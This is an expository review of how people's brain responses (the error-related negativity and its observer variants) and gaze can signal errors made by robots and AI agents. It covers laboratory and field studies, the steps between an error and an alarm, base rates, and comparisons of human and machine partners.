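# Detecting AI agents' errors from the gaze and brain responses of the people watching them

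## Implicit error signals and the steps between an error and an alarm

Implicit error detection means detecting a machine's mistakes by measuring how people react to those mistakes. People who watch a robot or an AI system make a mistake often react before they speak. Their brains produce a characteristic electrical response within a fraction of a second, their eyes move differently, and their facial expressions may change. Researchers record these reactions and train software to recognise them, so that the machine can stop, ask or correct itself before anyone complains. The *agent* is the robot, device or AI system. The *observer* is the person who watches, hears or reads what the agent does, also called the *listener* when the agent is speaking.

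Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, had people build a bench out of pipes and joints with a robot arm that fetched each pipe when they asked for it by colour. By design, the arm gripped the wrong pipe at some point after the third request. A participant might look sharply at the robot's hand and frown before saying that it was the wrong one. The system used cameras and a microphone, but no eye tracker. When the software classed a facial movement or a remark as a possible reaction to an error, the robot paused and asked a general question about how the task was going. The person's answer confirmed or ruled out an error.

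### Implicit signals and explicit feedback

An *implicit signal* is a reaction, such as a glance or a brain response, that the observer gives without intending to report anything. *Explicit feedback* is a deliberate report, such as a correction, a rating or a press of a stop button. The distinction comes from information retrieval, the study of search systems. *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (2018) says that people in that setting give implicit feedback when they judge documents for their own task, perhaps unaware that the system uses those judgements. Brain–computer interfaces are divided in a similar way. With an active interface, the user imagines a movement to issue a command. A passive interface monitors the user's mental state and, according to *Affective Aspects of Perceived Loss of Control*, does not rely on the user's awareness of the information exchanged. "Passive"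 and "implicit" are therefore near-synonyms in this field.

Keeping a signal implicit in an experiment takes some care. For *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) filmed the faces of people watching a simulated taxi pick up passengers and crash into obstacles. They paid participants in proportion to the taxi's earnings, so that the crashes mattered to them. They told participants only that the recordings were for research, so nobody had a reason to use facial expressions to teach the taxi.

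Implicit error signals are appealing partly because people produce them without extra effort. But frequent requests for explicit feedback can frustrate users, lower their trust and interrupt their work, as Mohamed Selim, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) note in *Do You (Dis)agree With Me?*, a study of people's gaze while they judged captions from a simulated AI system.

Implicit signals can also be fast. In the bench task, detection from face and voice took 7.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.8 seconds for spoken reports to the same robot and 11.2 seconds for a second group whose robot relied on spoken reports alone. When participants packed objects into boxes, implicit detection was slower than spoken reports to the same robot (5.4 seconds against 4.0), though the difference could be chance. Part of the delay in implicit detection probably came from the method, because the facial classifier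 had to find signs of a reaction in more than half of a four-second window before it raised a flag.

The strongest attraction of implicit signals may be that they occur even when people don't report an error. One participant in Stiber and colleagues' study had not planned to report an error, doubting that the robot could fix it, and did so only because the robot asked. Another told the researchers, "I feel uncomfortable saying that it did something wrong."

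Healthy users, however, can speak and use a mouse, and *Modeling temporal sequences of cognitive state changes* warns that passive brain interfaces have difficulty competing with those channels. Cui and colleagues themselves expect implicit feedback to carry less information in a given time than explicit feedback and to be harder to interpret. So the argument for a passive signal applies mostly when explicit feedback is missing, late or annoying to give.

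### Recording the brain and the eyes

*Electroencephalography* (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, recording a voltage trace from each one. Every trace mixes signals from thousands of simultaneous brain processes with noise from blinks, muscle activity and electrical interference, so the response to a single event is usually not visible in the raw recording.

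Researchers recover it by repetition. They present the same kind of event many times, align the recordings at the moment of the event and average them. What remains is the *event-related potential* (ERP), the part of the EEG that follows the event at a fixed delay. Suppose that trial *k* gives the recording

x_k(t) = s(t) + n_k(t),

where s(t) is the response at time *t* after the event and n_k(t) is noise with mean zero and variance σ², independent from one trial to the next. The average of *N* trials then has the expected value s(t) and the noise variance σ²/N. The typical size of the noise falls with the square root of *N*, so a hundred trials cut it to a tenth. The calculation assumes that the response has the same shape and delay every time, which is only roughly true, especially for the later parts of the response.

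One such ERP, the error-related negativity, appears within about 100 milliseconds of a person's own mistake. Engineers who try to recognise these responses by computer use *error-related potential* (ErrP) for any ERP to a perceived error. Their task is harder than the psychologist's because an agent makes a particular mistake once, so the alarm has to be based on a single noisy trial.

An *eye tracker*, placed on a desk or built into a pair of glasses, records many times a second where a person is looking. The eyes pause on one spot, often for a quarter to a third of a second, and then jump to another. Each pause is a *fixation*. To measure behaviour, researchers divide the scene into *areas of interest* and assign each look to one of them. A move from one area to another is a *gaze shift*. In *Gazing at Failure*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2025) had 27 people solve tangram puzzles with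 a robot. They marked out the robot's body, its gripper, the puzzle figure, the two partners' pieces and the experimenter as areas of interest, which lets a program count gaze shifts to the gripper, for example.

Aronson and Admoni (2018), in *Gaze for error detection during human-robot shared manipulation*, had already proposed that departures from a person's usual gaze pattern could reveal that something unexpected has happened. When the tangram robot put a piece in the wrong place, people departed from their usual pattern by shifting their gaze more often overall, with no detectable rise in the share of their gaze on the gripper.

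### The chain from error to alarm

For an error to end in an alarm, it must be visible (or audible) to the observer. The observer must attend to it, recognise it as wrong and react. The equipment must record the reaction and the software must decode it, that is, tell it apart from everything else in the recording. Finally the system must attribute the reaction to the agent's action. The probability of getting through the whole chain is a product:

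P(alarm | error) = P(visible | error) × P(attended | visible) × P(recognised | attended) × P(reaction | recognised) × P(decoded | reaction) × P(attributed | decoded)

The vertical bar means "given". Each factor is conditional on the error and all earlier steps, but the notation shows only the latest step. The formula excludes lucky alarms, in which the observer happens to react to something else while the agent is making a mistake.

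Because no factor can exceed one, the product can never be larger than its smallest factor. A better decoder improves the fifth factor but doesn't help when the observer was looking away from the error. When a laboratory experiment shows errors on a screen to a person with nothing else to do, the first two factors are close to one, so the measured accuracy reflects the remaining factors.

*Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2018) describes a similar sequence, based on research into how people process warnings. It runs from the symptom of a failure through attention, comprehension and motivation to a deliberate action by the user, and a bottleneck at one stage impedes the stages after it. An implicit signal removes the need for motivation but requires recording, decoding and attribution. The gain depends on whether the machine is better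 at those three steps than people are at making the effort to report errors.

An error can fail to trigger an alarm at any step. Some faults, such as missing data, produce no obvious symptom. Others are visible but go unnoticed, as when a few of the tangram players were so occupied with their own next piece that they overlooked the robot's movements. Users also see only what a robot does and, as *Helping or watching it happen* (2026) describes, must infer causes from that behaviour and from their own expectations, so they can miss a real error or perceive one that did not occur.

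*Signal or 'Noise'* (Stiber, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from outside a laboratory on the middle of the chain. The researchers left an autonomous coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks. It made 43 errors in front of customers, and 42 of them (97.67%) drew some reaction. That rate is impressive because each reaction required someone to notice the error, recognise it and respond. But the customers were standing in front of a machine that was making the drink they had ordered, and the count includes talking about the error and stepping in to help, neither of which is purely implicit. Implicit reactions generally came first. Reactions came an average of 18.8 seconds after the error became recognisable, but the spread was very wide, so a minority of late reactions probably pulls the average up.

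Decoding is difficult even for people. Cui and his five coauthors each watched one episode from each of 17 participants in their taxi recordings, without being shown what the objects meant. They used only the participant's face to rank three kinds of object by their value to the taxi. Five of the six did better than random ranking on average, but only one by a margin that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Software that used gaze had modest success in the caption study. Models trained on the individual user reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on agreement and on disagreement) of 0.684, where guessing gives 0.5, and models meant for everyone reached 0.570.

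Attribution, or working out what a person is reacting to, is the step whose difficulty is easiest to miss in a laboratory. Customers at the coffee robot also reacted to their friends, their phones and people walking past. Some who had seen the robot fail on an earlier visit reacted when it got the same step right. Others caused a new mistake by trying to help and thought the robot had made it. To reduce such confusion, the bench-building system ignored any reaction that did not fall within three seconds of the arm's movement. This rule suits an arm that moves and then stops, but it would be less useful for an agent that acts continuously or whose mistake is discovered long after the action.

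### Sensitivity, false alarms and base rates

The left-hand side of the chain formula is the detector's *sensitivity*, the share of errors that raise an alarm. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct actions that raise one. Raising sensitivity usually raises the false-alarm rate too. Coffee customers grimaced at 21% of the robot's errors and at no other time, so a detector that responded only to grimaces would raise few false alarms but miss most errors. Customers smiled at 60% of errors, but they also smiled at other times in 62% of interactions.

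A third quantity, the *base rate*, is the share of the agent's actions that are in fact wrong. It belongs to the agent and its task, and no improvement in the sensors changes it. Together the three determine how far a user can believe an alarm:

P(error | alarm) = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

When errors are rare, correct actions vastly outnumber them, and even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true ones.

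### Unseen, unrecognised and unreported errors

An observer can fail to report an error for different reasons. An *unseen* error is one the observer did not look at, because it had no visible sign or because they were looking elsewhere. An *unrecognised* error is one they looked at without noticing that anything was wrong. An *unreported* error is one they noticed but did not report.

In a precedent from radiology, Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and their colleagues tracked the eyes of clinicians searching chest X-rays for lung nodules, and used their gaze to classify the nodules they missed. Brunyé, Drew and colleagues (2019) describe the method in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*. A miss was a search error if the clinician never fixated the nodule, a recognition error if their gaze rested within 2.8 degrees of it for less than 600 milliseconds,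 and a decision error if it rested there longer. About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* warns that a single threshold may sort some misses wrongly, because different abnormalities take different times to recognise.

Search errors fit agents' errors closely, and the other types fit more loosely. In the terms used for agents, a radiologist who studies a nodule and wrongly judges it harmless has failed to recognise an error rather than withheld anything, even though they fixated on the nodule for a long time. A fixation also does not prove that the observer noticed what they were looking at. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes an experiment in which 20 of 24 radiologists failed to notice a picture of a gorilla in a stack of lung scans, although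 those who missed it had looked at it for about a third of a second on average.

A passive signal can help when an observer recognises an error but does not report it. The signal only has to replace the missing report, as it did for the participant who had not planned to speak up.

Unrecognised errors pose an empirical question. The chain above assumes that reactions follow recognition, but some might occur without it. Allowing for both routes gives

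P(reaction | attended) = P(recognised | attended) × P(reaction | recognised) + P(unrecognised | attended) × P(reaction | unrecognised)

and everything turns on the last factor. If the brain or the eyes respond to a mistake that the person does not notice, the second term is above zero and a detector could catch what the observer would have missed. The response would also have to differ from the response to correct actions, or it would add only false alarms. There is some encouragement from radiology, where Kundel, Nodine and Elizabeth Krupinski found that it helped readers to learn which spots they had looked at for a long time without marking. Wu and Wolfe add that in other contexts such feedback may not be very useful.

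When a person doesn't see an error, they have no reaction to decode, so a passive signal cannot help. An eye tracker can still show that they didn't look. Wu and Wolfe imagine one that alerts a radiologist to unexamined regions of an image. But experts skip some regions for good reason, and the alert would be the same whether or not a skipped region contained an error.

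## How the brain responds to errors, one's own and other people's

Researchers first found the brain's response to errors in people who had made the errors themselves. In 1968 the Soviet neurophysiologist Natalia Bekhtereva reported brain activity that accompanied mistakes made by patients with implanted electrodes, and called the mechanism behind it an "error detector". Around 1990 the groups of Michael Falkenstein in Dortmund and William Gehring in the United States independently recorded an error response from the scalp. Falkenstein's group called it the error negativity, but Gehring's name, the *error-related negativity* (ERN), is now more common. Researchers later found a similar response in people who only watch an error being made, and error detectors for robots and AI systems rely on this finding.

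### The error-related negativity

An ERN experiment needs a task that people understand at once but often get wrong, and many researchers use the *flanker task*. Five arrows appear for about a third of a second, and the participant presses a left or right button to match the direction of the middle one. The four outer arrows, or flankers, point either the same way as the middle arrow or the opposite way. When they point the opposite way, people in a hurry are more likely to press the wrong button. In *Is your error my concern?* (de Bruijn and von Rhein, 2012), participants made errors on 22.2% of trials with opposing flankers and on 6.7% of the others, so a few hundred trials produced enough errors to average the brain responses to them.

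When people press the wrong button in a task, the averaged electrical signal from their scalp shows a sharp negative deflection called the error-related negativity (ERN). It starts at about the moment of the press, peaks 50 to 100 milliseconds later, and is largest over the front and centre of the scalp. The review *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2017) gives its maximum size as about 15 microvolts (millionths of a volt). The ERN is larger when experimenters ask for accuracy rather than speed, and *Social context effects on error-related brain activity* reports a larger ERN in people who were competing with someone else.

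Correct presses also produce a negativity with much the same timing and location, but it reaches a maximum of about 5 microvolts. The brain's responses to right and wrong actions therefore differ mainly in size, and researchers usually measure the ERN by subtracting the average signal for correct presses from the average signal for errors.

The source of a signal recorded at the scalp has to be inferred, because different arrangements of sources inside the brain can produce the same pattern of voltages. Source models, brain imaging and recordings from inside the skull mostly point to the posterior medial frontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, and often to one part of it, the *anterior cingulate cortex* (ACC). This region does more than respond to errors. *The Role of the Medial Frontal Cortex in Cognitive Control* (Ridderinkhof, Ullsperger and colleagues, 2004) pooled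 imaging studies and found that bad outcomes, wrong responses, conflict between responses and uncertainty about a decision all activated largely overlapping areas.

A related response, the *feedback-related negativity* (FRN), appears 250 to 300 milliseconds after feedback that an outcome was worse than expected, again over the front and centre of the scalp. Many researchers attribute the ERN and the FRN to a single system that responds as soon as it has enough information to detect a failure, but the evidence is mixed. Somon and colleagues cite an experiment in which the sizes of the two responses were uncorrelated. Nieuwenhuis et al. (2005) recorded a large FRN but found that no part of the ACC region they examined responded differently to good and bad feedback. Clay Holroyd and colleagues proposed in 2008 that all feedback produces the negativity and that good news adds a positive wave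 that cancels it, in which case the FRN would reflect the absence of a response to success.

### The error positivity and errors that people do not notice

A slower positive wave, the *error positivity* (Pe), follows the ERN. It appears roughly 200 to 500 milliseconds after the error and is largest further back on the head than the ERN. The two usually occur together, but the ERN can occur without the Pe when people do not notice their mistakes.

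In a 2001 study by Sander Nieuwenhuis and colleagues, participants had to look away from a spot that suddenly appeared. They often glanced towards the spot before correcting themselves, frequently without being aware of it. An error-related negativity (ERN) followed these errors whether or not participants noticed them, while the error positivity (Pe) was much larger after errors they noticed. Muscle recordings show that people sometimes begin to contract the muscles of the wrong hand but stop before pressing the button. According to Somon and colleagues, these suppressed errors produce an ERN but no Pe.

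However, Scheffers and Coles found a smaller ERN after errors that participants did not judge to be errors, and several of the studies that Jan Wessel reviewed in 2012 had similar results. So the ERN still occurs when people are unaware of their errors, at least in some tasks, but it is often weaker.

This is encouraging for detecting unrecognised errors, but these experiments concern people's own mistakes. According to an early theory of the ERN, the brain compares the response it intended with an internal copy of the command it sent to the muscles. An observer has no such copy of someone else's command and has to see or hear the error. An ERN after a person's own unnoticed error is therefore weak evidence that an observer's brain responds to someone else's error when the observer doesn't notice it.

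### Three explanations of the ERN

Researchers still disagree about what the ERN reflects, and the main theories have different implications for observers.

Clay Holroyd and Michael Coles treat the error-related negativity (ERN) as a learning signal. In their 2002 *reinforcement-learning theory*, the brain keeps a running estimate of how well things are going. When an action turns out worse than expected, cells that release the neurotransmitter dopamine briefly reduce their activity. This drop reaches the anterior cingulate cortex, where it produces the ERN and helps train how the brain selects future actions. A surprising success briefly increases the cells' activity, so it should not produce an ERN.

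Matthew Botvinick and colleagues attribute the ERN to *conflict* between competing responses. In their model, conflict grows with the product of the responses' activations, so it is high only when both are active. After a hasty error, the brain keeps processing the arrows and the correct response becomes active before the wrong one has died down, so conflict peaks just after the press. The ERN can therefore arise without the brain identifying which response was correct. The theory has had mixed success. Somon and colleagues cite one experiment in which the ERN did not vary with the amount of conflict, and another in which simulated responses fitted the recorded ones badly. In an observer, conflict arises only if the observer's own brain also prepares the responses.

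In William Alexander and Joshua Brown's model, the medial frontal cortex learns to predict what follows an action and responds when the prediction is wrong, whether the result is better or worse than expected.

A simplified calculation shows where the learning and expectation theories part. Suppose that someone expects a correct action with probability *p*, and count a correct action as 1 and an error as 0. The prediction error is

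δ = outcome − p,

which equals −p after an error and 1 − p after a correct action. In the learning theory, the negativity depends on how far δ falls below zero. In the expectation theory, it depends on the size of δ whatever its sign. If *p* is 0.9, both theories lead to a strong response to an error (0.9) and little or none to a correct action. If *p* is 0.2, both lead to a weak response to an error (0.2), but a correct action now produces a strong response (0.8) in the expectation theory and none in the learning theory. Experiments in which errors are rare cannot separate the two.

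### Watching someone else make a mistake

Wolfgang Miltner and colleagues were among the first to look for the error response in observers. Their participants watched a simulated performance of a four-choice task, shown as symbols on a monitor. About 230 milliseconds after an error, the observers' EEG showed a negative wave over the centre of the scalp.

In 2004 Hein van Schie and colleagues at Nijmegen replaced the symbols with a real person. The 16 participants in their analysis first did 800 flanker trials themselves, using two small joysticks. Then they watched an experimenter across the table do another 800 and counted the errors. They could see the middle arrow and the experimenter's hands without moving their eyes. The negativity peaked 80 milliseconds after a participant's own wrong move and 252 milliseconds after a wrong move by the experimenter. The later response is called the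 *observer ERN* (oERN). A single source in the medial frontal cortex, placed to fit the participants' own errors, also accounted for 92.4% of the variation in the scalp pattern after observed errors. A source placed freely to fit the observed errors accounted for 92.5%.

In the same experiment, the researchers compared activity over the observers' left and right motor cortex, which indicates the hand a person is preparing to move. The activity began to favour the correct hand before the experimenter moved. This preparation continued to build after a correct move and faded quickly after a wrong one. The observers seem to have recognised mistakes by working out the answer for themselves and then seeing the experimenter depart from it. If so, the oERN occurs only when the observer already knows the right action.

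The oERN is also small. De Bruijn and von Rhein had 12 pairs of people take turns doing and watching a flanker task. The average voltage was −2.75 microvolts after an observed error and −0.74 after an observed correct response, a gap of 2.0 microvolts. For people's own responses, the gap was 5.8 microvolts, nearly three times as large. If the noise in a single trial were typically 10 microvolts, the observer's gap would be a fifth of the noise. A detector that must react to one error cannot reduce that noise by averaging over trials.

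The timing of observers' brain responses varies with what they see. *External Behavior Monitoring Mirrors Internal Behavior Monitoring* (Bates, Patel and Liddle, 2005) used a go/no-go task, in which people respond to some signals and hold back for others. Observers' responses in this study and a later one of the same type peaked at about 135 to 150 milliseconds, about 100 milliseconds earlier than in van Schie's experiment.

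Hearing another person's error may evoke a brain response, as seeing one can, but the evidence is slight. Karanasiou, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2009), in *Behavioral and brain pattern differences between acting and observing*, had one person match a tone by moving a slider while another listened. Both then heard the tone for the chosen position. Between 144 and 171 milliseconds after it began, the listeners showed a larger negative brain response if their partner had missed the target. But the analysis covered only six pairs, and the effect appeared at two of the 32 electrodes. Oddly, the people who had moved the slider showed no such difference between their own hits and misses.

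Everyday mistakes can produce a different waveform from the frontal negativity seen in button-press experiments. Van Elk, Bousardt and colleagues (2012), in *Using Goal- and Grip-Related Information for Understanding the Correctness of Other's Actions*, showed observers photographs of a person using pairs of household objects. In some sequences the person reached for the wrong object, such as the empty cup instead of the coffee pot, and in others they gripped the right object in the wrong place. In the 14 observers analysed, wrong objects produced a larger *P3*, a positive wave that often accompanies a shift of attention to something unexpected, than wrong grips did. A slower positive wave over the back of the head followed, and it lasted longer after wrong grips. Software trained only on the frontal negativity could miss these responses.

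Observers can also show a Pe. In *Embodying others in immersive virtual reality*, the Pe was similar whether people saw an avatar's errors from the avatar's viewpoint or from outside. *Electrocortical signatures of detecting errors in the actions of others* compared pianists, other musicians and people without musical training as they watched silent piano playing. The pianists detected the errors best and had a larger Pe, so the link between the Pe and noticing an error seems to hold for observed errors too.

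### Partners and opponents

Strictly read, the reinforcement-learning theory implies that people who profit from someone else's error should show no oERN, because the outcome is better than they expected. De Bruijn and von Rhein tested this by having pairs of people cooperate or compete for money. When cooperating, each pair started with a shared bonus of 10 euros and lost 10 cents for every error by either person. When competing, each person started with 5 euros, lost 10 cents for each of their own errors and gained 10 cents for each of their opponent's.

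The oERN appeared in both conditions, peaking at 232 milliseconds when the error cost the observer money and at 237 milliseconds when it earned them money, with no significant difference in size. With 24 participants, the study could have missed a modest difference. But the result is consistent with an earlier brain-imaging study by de Bruijn and colleagues (2009), which used the same payments. In that study, medial frontal areas responded to observed errors in both conditions, while the response of the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, depended on who gained. An EEG study by Koban and colleagues also found oERNs of similar size, although the response to a competitor's error came later.

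In gambling tasks, however, two studies that de Bruijn and von Rhein discuss found a larger FRN when the players were cooperating than when they were competing. This may be because an observer can see that a move in a flanker task is wrong as soon as it happens, whereas nobody knows the right choice in a gamble in advance, so the observer has only the gain or loss to go on.

Money and shared goals have a clearer effect on what people do next. People usually slow down on the trial after their own error, and often after seeing someone else's. In another experiment by de Bruijn and colleagues, the people who slowed most after their own errors also slowed after a partner's, but people sped up after an opponent's. Musco, Zazzera and colleagues reviewed this research in *Error observation as a window on performance monitoring in social contexts?* (2023) and weighed three explanations: observers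 simulate the action automatically, errors distract them because they are unexpected, or observers respond according to how much the other person's task matters to their own goals. They found somewhat more support for the explanation based on goals, but judged the evidence on rewards and error rates insufficient to settle the matter.

The review's meta-analysis of brain-imaging studies found that watching errors consistently activates the posterior medial frontal cortex and the anterior insula, a region folded beneath the side of the brain, according to the summary by Musco, Sacheli and colleagues (2025) in *Sharing errors with human and non-human agents*. They add that observers tend to slow down more when the error gets in the way of their own goal. An observer's brain may therefore register an error even when the observer has no stake in it and does little in response.

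### Wrongness or surprise

About one response in seven was wrong in de Bruijn and von Rhein's experiment, and fewer were wrong in van Schie's. Because the observed errors were rare, the oERN might be a response to surprise rather than to error. For an error detector, this is perhaps the most important question about the signal, because an action can be surprising without being wrong.

*Effects of trait empathy and expectation on the processing of observed actions* (Albrecht and Bellebaum, 2020) describes an earlier experiment by Kobza and Bellebaum that separated whether a choice was correct from whether observers expected it. Observers watched from above as a player tried to keep track of a ball under one of two moving shells. The task was easy, so they expected the player to choose correctly. In some games, however, the observers saw the ball switch shells and knew that the player had not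 seen it, so they expected a wrong choice. In these games the frontal negativity was larger after a correct choice than after an error.

That looks like a response to surprise, but the observers might have been responding to a mistake as the player would see it. A tricked player who picks the right shell has pointed to the one he believes is empty, so from his point of view the choice is a slip.

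Albrecht and Bellebaum varied the speed of the shells to decide between these readings. Faster shells make the player's choice harder to predict without changing which choice would be a slip. They recorded 33 observers of a fictitious player who was right exactly half the time. Speed weakened the observers' expectations. When asked, they expected a correct choice less often in tricked games, by about 35 percentage points when the shells moved slowly and 15 when they moved fast.

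The brain recordings gave less clear results. The trick made no detectable difference in the time window the researchers had planned to analyse, 250 to 420 milliseconds after the choice. They found an effect of expectation only in an earlier negativity, at about 160 milliseconds, which they examined after looking at the data. This negativity was smaller when observers expected the choice more strongly. The difference between a choice an observer never expected and one the observer always expected was small, about 0.65 microvolts.

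The planned time window even contained some evidence of a brain response to wrongness rather than surprise. In the fast games, errors produced a negativity about 0.8 microvolts larger than correct choices did. Across tricked and untricked games combined, the observers had little reason to expect either outcome more than the other, so surprise is a poor explanation of that difference.

In *Slip or fallacy?*, Albrecht and Bellebaum (2023) examined whether the size of a pianist's error affects the response to it. They recorded 21 pianists at a muted keyboard playing pieces with wide leaps, which often made them miss. Another 23 pianists, who had learned one of the pieces by heart, then watched silent videos of the first group's hands. If an observer's response reflects how wrong an action is, a bad miss might be expected to produce a larger response than a slight one.

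| Key pressed | Player's own response (microvolts) | Observer's response (microvolts) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct | −1.07 | −0.44 |
| One white key off | −1.87 | −1.19 |
| Two white keys off | −3.16 | −1.35 |

The players' ERN grew with the size of the miss. The observers' response was larger for errors than for correct notes, but did not differ significantly between small and large misses. Both kinds of miss were rare, with 290 small and 210 large ones among 6,600 correct notes in the videos. A further analysis showed that these frequencies could explain the observers' results just as well as wrongness could, so the results do not show which explanation is right.

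The response in this study also came much earlier than 250 milliseconds, within about 100 milliseconds on either side of the keypress. The hand's movement probably revealed the error before the key went down. Software that searches for the response at a fixed delay should therefore measure that delay from when the mistake became visible, which may be well before the action is complete.

After each video, the observers reported how many mistakes they had seen. Although they were experienced pianists who had been told to look for errors, they missed 45% of them on average in the videos where they did not overcount. How accurately they counted did not help to predict the size of their brain response. Because they gave only a total for each video, nobody knows which errors they missed or whether those errors still produced a brain response.

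Other experiments more directly support the view that observers respond to an action's wrongness rather than its rarity. *Error, rather than its probability, elicits specific electrocortical signatures* (2018) combined EEG with immersive virtual reality to address the problem that errors are usually rarer than correct actions. It attributes the observer's response to the error itself. In *Disentangling the impacts of outcome valence and outcome frequency*, participants saw a supposed partner's answers and then did a flanker trial of their own. They slowed down after the partner's errors both when half of the partner's answers were wrong and when 80% were. Rarity cannot explain the slowing at 80%, because errors were then more common than correct answers. However, slowing is a change in behaviour and may not depend on the same process as the oERN.

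Much of the observer's response seems to come from surprise, though the error itself probably adds to it in some tasks. Even a partial dependence on surprise could make a detector miss errors the observer expected and flag correct actions the observer didn't expect.

An error that the observer expects may evoke only a weak brain response. If a robot has dropped four of the last five cups it picked up, the person watching expects it to drop the next one, just as the observers of the shell game expected a tricked player to choose wrongly. The observer easily recognises the error when it happens, but the brain response may be too weak to decode.

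A correct action may look like an error if it surprises the person watching. If a driverless taxi leaves the main road to avoid a traffic jam that the passenger doesn't know about, the passenger may respond much as they would to a wrong turn. A detector that had learned to recognise surprise would raise a false alarm when the taxi had done something useful that the passenger would not have thought of.

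Because the brain's response depends on surprise, the detector's sensitivity also depends on how often the agent makes errors. People learn from experience how often an agent fails, and the more often it fails, the less each failure surprises them. The signal may therefore be weakest for the agents that make the most mistakes. A very reliable agent's rare errors should produce a stronger response, but false alarms, including those set off by surprising correct actions, then become the greater problem.

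## How the brain responds when a machine or AI system errs

The observers in van Schie's and de Bruijn's studies watched people, and a machine's errors may not evoke the same response. On one account, observers follow an action by simulating it with the brain areas they would use to make the same movement themselves. Musco and colleagues point out that this mechanism could fail when the partner has no human-like body. But observers can also detect an error by working out the right answer and comparing the partner's choice with it. Van Schie's observers seem to have done this, and it should work just as well for a machine.

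### Watching algorithms make mistakes

In *Learning From the Slips of Others*, de Visser, Beatty and colleagues (2018) replaced van Schie's experimenter with computer algorithms. They recorded 21 people and analysed data from 19. Participants alternated between doing a flanker task and watching an algorithm do it. While watching, they saw a single arrow, and about 600 milliseconds later one of two small circles lit up to show the direction the algorithm had chosen. Every 8 to 24 trials, a prompt asked whether the last choice had been right, which kept participants attentive.

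The algorithms' errors evoked an oERN. About 220 milliseconds after the circle lit up, the voltage was 2.0 microvolts lower after errors than after correct choices. De Bruijn and von Rhein found the same gap for human partners, although voltages from different laboratories are only roughly comparable. The participants' own errors produced a gap of 10 microvolts. A Pe followed the oERN at about 315 milliseconds and was 4.2 microvolts larger after errors than after correct choices. De Visser and colleagues suggest that the Pe may be the more reliable signal for monitoring artificial agents.

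Two of the four algorithms were right 90% of the time and the other two 60%. The Pe differed between errors and correct choices by 6.1 microvolts for the reliable algorithms and by 2.4 for the unreliable ones, so the signal can be weaker for a machine that errs more often. The oERN showed no detectable effect of reliability, perhaps because it was too small to stand out from the noise.

Participants also rated how much they trusted each algorithm. The Pe was larger when trust was higher, while the oERN was unrelated to trust. But participants had more trust in the algorithms that erred less often. The rarity of the errors alone could therefore explain the larger Pe, so this result does not establish that the Pe measures trust.

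The algorithms' reputation mattered less than their performance. The researchers described two algorithms as the work of top programmers and two as the work of poor ones, with one reliable and one unreliable algorithm in each pair. These descriptions had no detectable effect on brain responses, and they affected trust ratings only until participants had watched each algorithm for a while. Participants could easily spot errors because the task was to identify which way an arrow pointed. De Visser and colleagues expect reputation to have a more lasting effect when the task is harder to judge, as most work given to AI systems is.

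### Human and machine partners compared

Unlike that experiment, *Human or not human?* (2019), by Bertille Somon and colleagues, included a human partner. Participants supervised a person and an automated system on another version of the flanker task. Both partners' errors evoked an *N2*, a negative wave that often follows conflicting or unexpected events, and then a P3. The two waves resemble the oERN and the Pe, and researchers don't always use the names consistently. The P3 was smaller for the system's errors than for the person's. Somon's group had not clearly predicted this difference and wanted others to replicate it. The response to both partners also weakened when the task was difficult.

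Czeszumski, Gert and colleagues (2021), in *Coordinating With a Robot Partner Affects Neural Processing Related to Action Monitoring*, found a difference in the opposite direction. Two partners held the ends of a frame with a tablet in the middle and tilted it to guide a virtual ball around a circular track. Each of the 12 people in the analysis played with another participant and, separately, with a two-armed robot. Every few seconds, at random, the software pushed the ball outwards. The brain's response to these pushes was stronger over the front and centre of the scalp when the partner was the robot.

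However, the software caused these errors, not the partner. The ball also moved faster and strayed further from the track when two people played. The analysis corrected for the ball's movement, but a push may simply be more surprising when a robot has been keeping the ball steady. The study is therefore weak evidence about how people respond to a robot's own mistakes.

Musco and colleagues controlled the comparison more tightly and used brain imaging instead of EEG. In their 2025 experiment, 24 people took turns with an on-screen partner to play musical notes. In some blocks, the two had to produce a melody together, and a wrong note by the partner meant losing a point. In others, each had a separate note to play, and the partner's performance made no difference to the participant. The partner was supposedly either a person, shown as a hand, or a computer, shown as a robotic piston. In fact,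 the same software controlled both and played the wrong note half the time.

Errors by either partner activated the posterior medial frontal cortex and the anterior insula, with no detectable difference between human and computer partners. People also slowed down by similar amounts after human and computer errors. When the goal was shared, they took about 9% longer to respond after a person's error than after a correct note, and about 10% longer after a computer's error. When the goals were separate, they slowed by about 4% for both. A statistical comparison favoured no difference between partners over some difference by about four to one.

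The finer pattern of brain activity did differ between human and non-human partners. When the goal was shared, software could distinguish the two from the response to errors with 70.8% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. When the goals were separate, its accuracy was 58.3%, which could be chance. Participants only partly believed that another person was really playing, with a median rating of 54.5 on a scale from 0 to 100. A more convincing human partner might therefore have produced a larger difference.

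Other comparisons of behaviour mostly agree. Musco and colleagues report that *To err is human* (Neszmélyi and Pfister, 2025) and studies by several other groups found similar adjustments after human and machine errors. One exception they list is Pfister, Weller and Kunde (2020), which compared how much people slowed down after a partner's errors and after a machine's malfunctions.

A machine can also err by misreading its user's intention. Zubarev (2018) compared the brain's responses to people's own wrong movements, to negative feedback and to wrong output from a brain–computer interface. All three responses had largely overlapping sources in the medial frontal and medial parietal cortex, which fits the view that a single system produces both the ERN and the FRN.

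For an error detector, it matters more that machines' errors evoke a brain response than whether that response is slightly larger or smaller than the response to a person's errors. The difference is a problem only if engineers train the detector on data from people watching other people instead of the machine in question.

### Disagreement with an AI system

In all of these tasks, the observer could easily tell what the right outcome was. But people often consult an AI system because they don't know the answer, and then they can notice only that its answer differs from their own.

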